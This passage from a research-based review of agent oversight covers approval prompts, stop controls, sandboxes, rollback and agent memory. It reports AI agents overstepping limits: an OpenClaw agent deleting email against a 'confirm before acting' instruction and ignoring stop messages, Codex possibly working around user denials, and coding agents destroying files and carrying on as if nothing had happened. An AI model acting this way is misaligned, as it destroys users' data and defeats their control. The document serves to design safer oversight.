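| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final step only arranged that information, and the evidence that it helped is inconclusive. On average, people using the log approved 1.95 of the six unsafe requests, and people using the ledger approved 1.45. With only 20 people in each group, a few unusually careful people could produce that difference. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore be much better than the log or no better at all. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

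The one-sentence explanation didn't help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on several earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either design. One sentence may be too short to explain how those steps led to the violation.

The better prompts also took longer to answer. At the median times in the study, answering 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with ledgers. Few people would keep spending that long on approvals every day, so detailed prompts make sense only if the product rarely shows prompts.

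Participants also refused more legitimate requests as the prompts became more detailed. These refusals matter more when most requests are harmless, as they are in practice, than when half are unsafe. If ten in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the ledger would prevent about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. People would probably behave differently if unsafe requests were that rare, most likely by approving more requests of both kinds, but nobody has tested the ledger under those conditions.

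The tracking software may be more useful than the prompt. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions by itself in simulated tasks with two small models, unsafe actions fell from 52 to six in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to seven with the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The software distinguishes actions that break the rules from actions for which it lacks evidence, and the researchers suggest sending the latter to the user with an explanation of what is missing. That seems right, but it only works if the software can observe everything the agent does, which is hard to arrange when an agent uses several companies' services.

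A prompt should also tell the user whether and how the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees cared about this a great deal, since deleting a file that has a backup is different from deleting the only copy, but a prompt may show the same command for both.

### What a refusal should mean

When a user clicks "deny", most agents look for another way to finish the task, which is often what the user wants. However, one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the denial.

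"Deny" can mean two things. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be objecting to opening that file, or to anything that involves using the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let people express the difference. Two buttons would be enough, such as "Not this way" and "Don't do this at all". For the second, the software has to block later actions that would reach the same result by other means.

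Codex already applies something like the stricter meaning when its automated reviewer refuses an action. The agent is told not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and to continue only if it has a substantially safer alternative. The user can overrule the reviewer, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. A user's refusal should probably carry at least as much weight as a model's.

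### Matching approval to reversibility and stakes

People want more control over some of an agent's actions than others. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. For each task, they rated their trust in the agent and their wish to approve its actions from 1 to 5. For emailing a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish to approve actions averaged 4.65. For choosing the final version of an assignment to submit, the averages were 3.80 and 2.40, although the researchers had classed this as the task with the highest stakes.

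The students generally considered the email adequate, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without checking with them. One had explicitly asked the agent to send it but still expected it to pause first. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked permission first. They attribute the reaction to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. They acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in other ways. In the assignment task, the agent only gave advice, so the students could check the file before anything happened.

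People's wish to approve an action suggests where a prompt would feel justified, and people are more likely to read prompts they consider justified. It isn't evidence that they would use the approval well, as Yan's participants showed. Together with the evidence on fatigue, these preferences support defaults like the following.

| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Run it and log it. Example: drafting an itinerary in the user's notes | Run it, keep the old version and show the change. Example: rewriting a shared budget |
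| Hard to undo | Use a narrow standing rule, or automated review that asks if consent is unclear. Example: sending an RSVP that the user requested | Ask every time, and show the exact action and its consequence. Example: buying a non-refundable ticket or emailing a client |

The table is based on judgement because no study has compared all four cases. Where an action belongs in it depends on what happens in practice rather than the type of command. For example, a budget with a full version history is easy to restore, but only if someone notices the mistake before anyone acts on the figures.

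An agent should ask before doing anything outside the request, such as adding travel insurance to a booking, even when the sum is small, because the request can't count as consent. Some actions should be off limits from the start. About 62% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of a machine. A product could set these permissions to "never" by default and let the user make exceptions, so people wouldn't have to make the choice that most of Yan's participants postponed.

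### Signs that approval has become a reflex

A company that relies on approval prompts should check whether people still read them. It can look for several signs in its own usage data:

- People answer faster than they could read. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word prompt takes 15 seconds, so a median response of two seconds means that most people are not reading it.
- They take no longer over a request to delete files than over a routine one, and approve both equally often.
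- Refusals become rarer as a session goes on, although the actions are no safer.
- Users write very broad "allow" rules or turn the prompts off.
- When they look through the finished work, they object to actions that they had approved.

None of these is conclusive. A programmer who has seen the same test command 50 times can recognise it in a second, and an experienced user may have good reasons for a broad rule. The direct test is to show people a dangerous request that will never run and count how many refuse it, as Anthropic did. The test should also include legitimate requests, because otherwise someone who denies everything would get a perfect score. The dangerous request should appear at different points in a session. If people catch most dangerous requests among the first ten prompts but hardly any after the fiftieth, they understand the prompts, so the company should reduce the number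 of prompts before rewriting them.

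## Letting people watch, stop and take over from the agent

When a standing rule or an automated reviewer lets an agent act without an approval prompt, the user's remaining protection is to notice a problem and interrupt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts interrupting, pausing and taking over among five practical forms of oversight, because without them the agent's surroundings can change faster than a person can correct the agent. This protection can fail if the control doesn't stop the agent, or if nobody is paying enough attention to use it.

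### What happens after someone presses stop

Suppose an agent is clearing old newsletters out of someone's mailbox and the user sees it deleting personal messages. When the user presses stop, one deletion request is already on its way to the mail server, hundreds more are waiting, and two sub-agents are sorting other folders.

The waiting deletions are easy to deal with. The software starts no further actions and holds the queue until the user decides what to do with it. It shouldn't resume the queue when the user next types a message, because they may only be asking what happened.

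A request already sent is harder to stop, because closing the connection doesn't recall it. The server may still carry it out, so the software should wait for a reply or check the mailbox before reporting the outcome. Aborting at once is safe only for a step that changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a page. Smaller requests also make a stop more effective. If the agent deletes 300 messages in one request, a stop may have no effect until all 300 are gone, whereas deleting ten at a time limits further losses to ten.

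The signal also has to reach both sub-agents, any program the agent has started and any task it has scheduled for later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists revoking credentials among the things a person must be able to do. Revoking them is a good backstop because a sub-agent that missed the signal can't delete anything once its mailbox login stops working.

The user then needs to know where the work halted. With invented figures, the screen might show this:

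| Part of the job | State after the stop |
|---|---|
| Deletions that the mail server confirmed | 212 messages |
| Request sent, no reply yet | Up to 10 messages; checking the mailbox |
| Deletions not started | 640 messages, on hold |
| Sub-agents | Both stopped |
| Scheduled tasks | "Weekly clean-up" is still active |

These lines should come from the action log, not from the model. If the interface showed only "Stopped", the user would not see the request in the second row or the task in the last one. Recovering the 212 messages is a separate problem that depends on whether the mailbox keeps deleted mail.

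The AI Agent Index counts the agents that have a documented way to stop them, but a buyer can't tell from that count whether stopping an agent also stops its sub-agents, or what the screen reports afterwards.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her real inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages without asking. In the Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes her account on X: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the Mac mini where the agent was working.

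The story is based on Yue's posts and screenshots. According to Krebs on Security (2026), they showed her sending the agent instant messages ordering it to stop. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while a conference speaker quoted by Ahmed said it had deleted the entire inbox.

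Yue's first instruction may have failed because the agent no longer had it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation when it becomes too long for the model. If the shortened version leaves out "confirm before acting", the model continues without that rule. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but it would explain why the agent behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, which gave the software less to condense.

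The stop messages had a different weakness, which was that they relied on the model to act on them. When a user types "do not do that", as Yue did, the software normally passes the words to the model as more text. The model has to receive them between actions, interpret them as overriding the task, and comply. An enforced stop bypasses the model, because the software that carries out its tool calls stops running them. Yan also concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary words is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

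OpenClaw may have had an enforced stop that Yue, an AI safety researcher, couldn't find in an emergency. PC Gamer quotes a reply to her saying that the single word "stop" aborts whatever the agent is doing, and that the user should repeat it if several tasks are queued. Her screenshots showed variations on the command but never the word alone.

A visible stop button on every device the user can assign work from would avoid this, provided that one press also stops the queued tasks. The software could also pause whenever a message contains "stop" and ask what the user meant. This would sometimes cause an unnecessary delay of a few seconds, for example when the user writes "don't stop until every folder is done".

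IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that "It won't happen again". The promise is no more reliable than the original instruction, since both are text that a later session may not include.

### Taking over and handing back

Users often want to do one step of a task themselves without ending the whole task. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets them do this. Before each action, the agent highlights the part of the page it intends to use and explains why. The user has five seconds to pause or reject the action before it runs automatically. If they take over, they can do as many steps on the page as they like, then press "resume".

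The agent needs a record of what the user did, or it may repeat or undo their work. CowPilot records the user's clicks, typing and page changes, and a language model rewrites them in the same format as the agent's actions. The agent then continues from a history that includes both the user's actions and its own.

Ou and colleagues tried this on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites, with three of the authors acting as users.

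| | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Small Llama model alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Small Llama model with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o as the agent, people took 15.2% of the steps and the success rate almost doubled. They usually stepped in when the agent was stuck or had made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

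Handing control back to the agent worked less well than the headline result suggests. The agent took the final step in only 52% of tasks, barely more than the 48% it completed alone, so most of the improvement came from tasks that the person finished. The users were also close to ideal supervisors, because they had helped to build the system and had a reason to watch every step. CowPilot treats silence as consent, so someone who looks away for six seconds loses the chance to object. That is acceptable for opening a menu, but the agent should wait for the user's answer before making a payment.

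Recording what people do during takeover also creates a privacy problem, because they often take over to enter a password or card number, and CowPilot's method captures text typed into fields. A safer design would record that the user signed in and give the agent the resulting page, but not the keystrokes.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents, the agent can start the handover itself. According to prerelease documentation, it asks a person chosen by the company when it needs confirmation or more information. That person may not have started the task or seen any of it. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they need to learn the current state before they can take over, so the request should include what the agent has done, what it was about to do and why it stopped.

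### Steering several agents at once

Someone running six agents cannot watch each step for five seconds. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source interface for this situation. Each agent appears as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Opening a desk shows the agent's activity, timeline, files and commands, and any sub-agents appear beside it.

A user can steer an agent by sending it a direct message or by editing the written task. A message interrupts the agent and redirects it, while an edit takes effect only after the agent finishes its current turn, which could take a long time in a task that runs for hours. A user who adds "don't email anyone" to the task description may think the restriction applies immediately. The interface should show that the edit is pending and offer to interrupt the agent.

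In one study, eight participants answered questions about finished runs in an average of 90 seconds with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the agent's standard dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one very low dashboard score contributed to that gap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested live steering, so it isn't known whether the cartoon office helps people notice when one of six agents needs to be stopped.

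AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a model that checks whether idle agents have finished and sends them back to work if they haven't. In 50 runs with one small model, a single check raised the average share of required files produced from 44% to 78%. The test did not check whether the files' contents were correct. A manager like this can save a person from chasing unfinished work, but it can't replace a stop control because it mainly keeps agents working.

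### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people supervised Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

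Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder read the same figures less favourably, noting in a heading that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since 9% is almost double 5% but still leaves 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners tend to step back as they grow more confident in an agent, which fits the rise in automatic approval but gives no reason to expect closer watching.

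The rate per turn is also hard to interpret. People who don't stop to approve actions may have longer turns, which give them more chances to interrupt. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success on their hardest tasks doubled.

Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. Claude classified these reasons. In a later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic checked a model's labels against automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. The reasons for interruptions can't be checked this way because no comparable record shows why a user interrupted.

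Logs from one product can show how often people interrupt, after how long and with which settings, but not whether they were looking at the screen or how many errors they missed. If users interrupted 90 of 1,000 turns and caught a serious mistake each time, their supervision was excellent if 100 turns contained such a mistake, but poor if 400 did. The interruption rate would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to examine a sample of the uninterrupted turns to tell them apart.

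The people in the comparison also differ. All had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was using Claude Code about five times a day or more. People who disliked it had presumably stopped using it. Most people in the comparison were doing software work, where a user can inspect and test the code, and their habits may not apply to someone whose agent books travel.

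The study's finding about Claude's own pauses may be more useful to designers. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be pausing at the right moments, but these pauses don't require the user to be watching.

### Watch mode and manipulative websites

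Watch mode is meant to keep the user present during the riskiest work. OpenAI introduced it with Operator in January 2025. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email, the agent worked only under the user's supervision and paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

A list of sites that require supervision is easy to enforce but matches risk poorly. The user has to supervise the agent while it reads a newsletter on a listed site, but may not have to when it places a non-refundable order with a small, unlisted shop. Requiring supervision for certain actions, such as sending, paying or deleting, would match the risk better, but the software would have to recognise those actions on any website before they happen. A sensible product would therefore use both methods.

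Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well people supervise an agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. They built 16 sites with one dark pattern each. The 22 participants, who did not know what the study was about, did eight tasks themselves and supervised the agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

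The table shows how often people avoided seven of the traps, and what Operator did in an earlier test without a supervisor.

| Trap | Operator unsupervised | Person alone | Person supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | Avoided it | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Choice that leads somewhere unexpected | Avoided it | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Box ticked in advance | Stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
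| Confusingly worded question | Stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | Stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | Stopped to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Stopped to ask | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in only ten. The rates did not change in four tasks, where everyone avoided the trap with or without supervision, and they fell in two. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

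Watching may not explain all of the improvement either. Operator avoided 11 of the traps by itself, which left supervisors of those tasks little to do. It stopped to ask in the other five, and supervised runs did worst on those, where the decision was most clearly the person's. Participants also avoided some traps by abandoning a task as soon as anything looked odd. They lost nothing by skipping a recording, but a real shopper would still need the item.

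Supervision also narrowed what people saw. Participants reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this narrowed focus attentional tunnelling. A supervisor who follows every click may still miss a cheaper item beside the one the agent chose. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and some missed actions while switching. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

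*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents with 48 participants on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they could correct visible ones. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

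Chen and colleagues conclude from what participants said that intervention depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it needed a decision. This fits Tang's study, where participants accepted most of what the agent did but almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to. Watch mode should therefore mark risky moments as well as require the user to be present. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests what to mark. It proposes organising the display around the user's expectations for the task, so that the user supervises changes to those expectations and doesn't have to approve every action. On a shopping site, the agent would carry on through the menus but stop and show the message "This shop wants you to create an account, which you didn't ask for".

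### What driver monitoring shows about attention

Partly automated cars have already been a test of the idea that a person can supervise automation as long as they are present. The system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. To check that drivers were watching, Tesla's Autopilot relied mainly on detecting small turning forces on the steering wheel.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigated a fatal 2018 Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California. It concluded that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash. After an earlier fatal crash, the Board had called force on the steering wheel a poor measure of driver engagement.

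The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reached a similar conclusion after examining many more crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the collision, and five seconds is also how long CowPilot gives its users to object. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks. Four months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether this was enough, partly because cars with the update had still crashed.

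A watch mode that checks for an open tab and a moving mouse is like a car that checks for a hand on the wheel. A camera could follow the user's eyes, as some cars do, but many people would object to having one on while they read their email. Even a user who is looking at the screen may not be judging the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues, who tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses, distinguish how carefully people think they checked an agent's work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they resolved the fault, which is the only one of the three that shows the supervision worked.

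Users would probably click through "Are you still there?" out of habit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites earlier research in which interruptions helped only when they made people think. Before sending a contract, the agent could ask the user to pick the recipient from three names, which someone who hasn't been following can't do reliably. If nobody answers, the agent can leave the contract unsent, whereas a car would keep moving while it waited for the driver. A company could also test supervisors by occasionally planting an error, as it can with approval prompts.

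## Confining the agent and undoing its actions

If nobody stops an agent in time, the damage depends on what the agent could reach and whether anyone can reverse what it did. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, while snapshots and staged changes make some of its mistakes reversible. These measures work even when the user isn't watching, so they are a useful backup when people ignore prompts and watch modes.

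### What a sandbox limits

The operating system enforces a sandbox, so its limits don't depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic describes two boundaries in Claude Code's sandbox, one around files and one around the network. An agent needs both because it could send a private file to a stranger's server if only its file access were limited, and could damage any document on the computer if only its network access were.

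By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It needs approval before it contacts a new website, but it can read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks access. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

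Accounts are harder to confine because the connection that lets an agent search a mailbox can also let it delete messages. The mail service therefore has to impose the limit, for instance by granting read-only access. A sandbox can at least let a command use an account without giving it the real key. In an optional setup, Claude Code gives the command a placeholder, and a relay program outside the sandbox swaps in the real key only for requests to approved sites.

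A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not the agent's file-editing tools or its connectors to outside services. Someone who sees "Sandbox: on" could easily assume it covers everything.

### What the screen should tell the user

The user needs to know whether confinement is working, what the agent can reach, and whether anything has crossed the boundary. The table shows what five coding agents display about this, according to their documentation (Anthropic; OpenAI, *Sandbox*; Cursor, *Terminal*; Zed, *Sandboxing*; Google, *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)*).

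| Agent | Sandbox by default | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | A panel with the settings and any missing components; "unsandboxed" in the title of some approval prompts |
| Codex | On | A permissions selector; on Linux, a startup warning if a component is missing |
| Cursor | On | A notice and a request for approval when a command needs to run outside the sandbox |
| Zed | On | A padlock that shows the sandbox's state on hover; prompts that name the access the agent wants and its reason |
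| Gemini CLI | Off | A status indicator at the bottom of the screen, which the user can hide |

A sandbox setting can be on while the sandbox isn't running. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program runs commands without it by default, though the user can make it quit instead. On Linux, Zed may also run commands without a sandbox and put a warning in the command's output, where many people won't look. An indicator should therefore show what the operating system is enforcing for the current command. Cursor has a value like this on Linux, "fully_enforced", but provides it to scripts for diagnosis.

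Feng and colleagues suggest that a display of the sandbox's health could include its age and any evidence of leaks, but they do not say which measures are best. Age is easy to measure but not very informative. Although a sandbox may accumulate extra permissions over time, even a new one may have the wrong settings. A list of the permissions added since the session began would be more useful.

Testing the sandbox is better still. Anthropic tells users to do this by asking Claude to do things the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the home folder. A product could run a harmless test like this at the start of each session and show the result and the time. A pass would prove only that the sandbox enforced that one limit at that moment.

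Software can also count blocked attempts and list the commands that ran outside the sandbox with permission. Leaks are much harder to measure, because software can't report a leak it didn't detect. "No leaks detected" could mean that nothing escaped or that nobody was monitoring the right place. Feng and colleagues warn that poor measures could make a broken sandbox appear to work. Even a simple status panel can miss a fault. Earlier versions of Claude Code didn't check for an Ubuntu restriction that can stop the sandbox from working, so their status panel didn't report it.

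People can also misread an accurate indicator. The padlock in web browsers meant the connection was encrypted, but *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, 2022) found that 89% of 1,880 survey respondents had misconceptions about it. Google later removed the icon from Chrome. According to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, the company cited research in which only 11% of participants understood it correctly.

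Nobody seems to have tested whether people misread Zed's padlock in the same way, but a few plain lines of text would make mistakes less likely. The interface could show "Can change: this project. Can read: most files on this computer. Can contact: no websites. Not confined: your email connector."

### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Even a sandbox that works perfectly lets an agent ruin the files it is supposed to edit. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

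The researchers classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They defined their labels by analysing 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report a measure of agreement.

User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (six reports involved both). For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command, "python3 setup.py", but not what the script would do to the user's files. In one report, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

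Flaws in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, and the model's mistakes contributed to 168. In 28 reports, the agent had lost an instruction during compaction, and Summer Yue suspected the same had happened with her inbox.

Among the confirmed harms and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

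These figures come from user reports, so they don't show how often agents damage files. Someone who quickly restores a file has little reason to post about it, which probably inflates the share of permanent losses. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but people who never notice a loss don't report it. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot don't show which is safer, because the researchers didn't adjust for how much people use each tool.

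### How staging and snapshots work

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state of some files, and rollback means returning to it. With staging, the agent works on a separate version, and the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. Zhong and colleagues combined these in YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux. Suppose a clean-up command rewrites a file of notes and deletes an old draft:

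1. YoloFS copies the notes to a separate store and changes only the copy. It marks the draft as deleted but leaves the real file in place.
2. The agent sees the folder as though both changes had happened, so it can keep working.
3. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.
4. If the deletion looks wrong, the agent returns to the previous snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was the mistake.
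5. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes, then accepts them, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Staging can't undo a read, such as an agent reading a password, so by default YoloFS prompts the user before the agent reads anything in their home folder. The prompt names the file, and the user can save their answer as a rule that applies no matter which command tries to open the file. If the user doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies access.

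The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one task, a command meant to check code for errors deleted two files, which the agent called "unusual for a linting tool".

The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks. In one, an installation script had overwritten the project's settings, and the agent considered this "safe and expected". The real files were still intact because the changes were waiting for review, but no person took part in the experiment, so it isn't known whether users would have rejected the changes. A hurried user may well overlook damage that the agent considered normal. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, whereas a user of a real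 project might have to review hundreds of changed files.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of user responses per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so the main advantage of YoloFS over Codex's sandbox is the ability to undo changes.

### What no rollback can reverse

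The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It warns that this count combines different operations: restoring stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world.

If software has kept the earlier version of a local file, it can undo an edit exactly. It can only compensate for a payment, because a refund is a second transaction and may leave the user with a fee or a week without the money. A sent email may be even harder to remedy, because the recipient may have read it and acted on it before a correction arrives.

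Staging can also apply to actions other than file changes. A product can hold an email in an outbox for ten minutes or leave an order unsubmitted, so the user can still cancel it. This shouldn't slow most work, since fewer than one in a hundred agent actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's February 2026 study. The delay helps only if someone checks what is being held, so serious irreversible actions still need approval.

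Rollback gets more complicated when a task changes several systems. If an agent creates a local file and updates a remote database, undoing only the file change leaves the two inconsistent. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that saves and restores both together. It doesn't rewind the agent's conversation, so the agent still has a record of what failed. Claude Code lets the user choose whether to rewind the conversation. Rewinding it while keeping the file changes is risky because the agent then continues without a record of those edits.

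The user also has to pick the right snapshot. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot can contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions. A label such as "Before deleting old drafts; all 12 tests passed" would give the user a reason to choose one snapshot over another. Timestamps alone don't help much with that choice.

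### Undoing 40 edits, a deleted folder and a message

Suppose an agent reorganises a website. It edits 28 files with its own editing tools, a background sub-agent edits eight, and a shell command changes four more and deletes a folder of images. The agent then messages a client that the new site is ready. When the user discovers that the agent misunderstood the request, they want everything back as it was.

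The table compares three ways to undo an agent's work. It assumes that the snapshot covers the whole project and was taken before the work began, and that staging covers every file change.

| Part of the work | Claude Code's rewind | Whole-project snapshot | Staged changes, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 files edited directly | Restored | Restored | Real files never changed |
| 8 files edited by the sub-agent | Not restored | Restored | Real files never changed |
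| 4 files changed by the shell command | Not restored | Restored | Real files never changed |
| Deleted folder | Not restored | Restored if it was in the project | Real folder never deleted |
| Message to the client | Still sent | Still sent | Still sent |

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts. The user picks a prompt from the rewind menu and chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic says that rewinding doesn't cover changes made by shell commands or most sub-agents, and recommends the version-control program Git for permanent history. In this example, rewinding would leave 28 old files alongside 12 new ones, which might work worse than either complete version. The user could recover the old versions of those 12 from Git only if they had saved them there beforehand.

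Google's *Checkpointing* explains that Gemini CLI can save a snapshot of all the project's files before its editing tools change anything, and that it keeps the snapshot separate from the user's own Git history. The feature is off by default. Restoring the whole snapshot would presumably also erase any changes the user had made since. Cursor puts a "Restore Checkpoint" button on earlier requests. Its checkpoints track only the agent's changes, so Cursor advises using Git for permanent history.

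After a rewind, the screen should list what the rewind didn't restore. Claude Code partly does this by warning how many linked files it skipped. It can't list the shell command's changes because it never tracked them. A complete account would be "28 files restored; 12 files and one folder not restored; message to client sent at 14:10".

Even a complete restoration would create a new problem, because the client has been told about a site that would no longer exist. The agent could draft a correction, but the user should check it before it goes out.

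## Letting people see and edit what the agent remembers

What an agent has saved to memory remains after a user undoes its work. If an agent botches the reorganisation of a client's website, the user can restore every file, but the agent may have noted that the client prefers the new layout. It could then repeat the mistake on the client's next project. An editable memory lets the user find that note and correct or delete it, but this only helps if the agent then stops using the original version.

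### What agent memory contains

Agent memory can include five kinds of information, shown here with invented examples.

| Kind | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | The model, from what the user said | "Flies from Newark" |
| Inference | The model, from what the user did or asked for | "Prefers morning flights", after two morning bookings |
| Summary of past work | The model | "Compared fares to Chicago; user chose the refundable one" |
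| Instruction file | Usually the user | "Use the company's travel template" |
| Searchable past conversations | The software, which saves them as they happened | The chat in which the user booked the flight |

In Claude Code, the user writes instruction files and the model keeps separate notes, as Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains. The model reads both as context, so the instructions in them aren't enforced. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, so it may remember something about a user from an email they received but never discussed with it.

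### How one entry affects many tasks

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a vegetarian menu because a friend is coming to dinner, and the model saves "User is vegetarian". Months later, the user asks for a restaurant recommendation for a work lunch. The software retrieves the entry because it concerns food and adds it to the model's prompt, so the model searches for vegetarian restaurants. OpenAI gives dietary preferences as an example of how memory can refine a restaurant search. The user sees a sensible list, with no sign that it leaves out most of the restaurants in town.

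The same entry could later affect a grocery order, an airline meal and a hotel booking. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude's chat and its Cowork agent would share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. According to the announcement, correcting a company's old name once fixes it in every later conversation. A wrong entry also carries into every later conversation until someone notices it.

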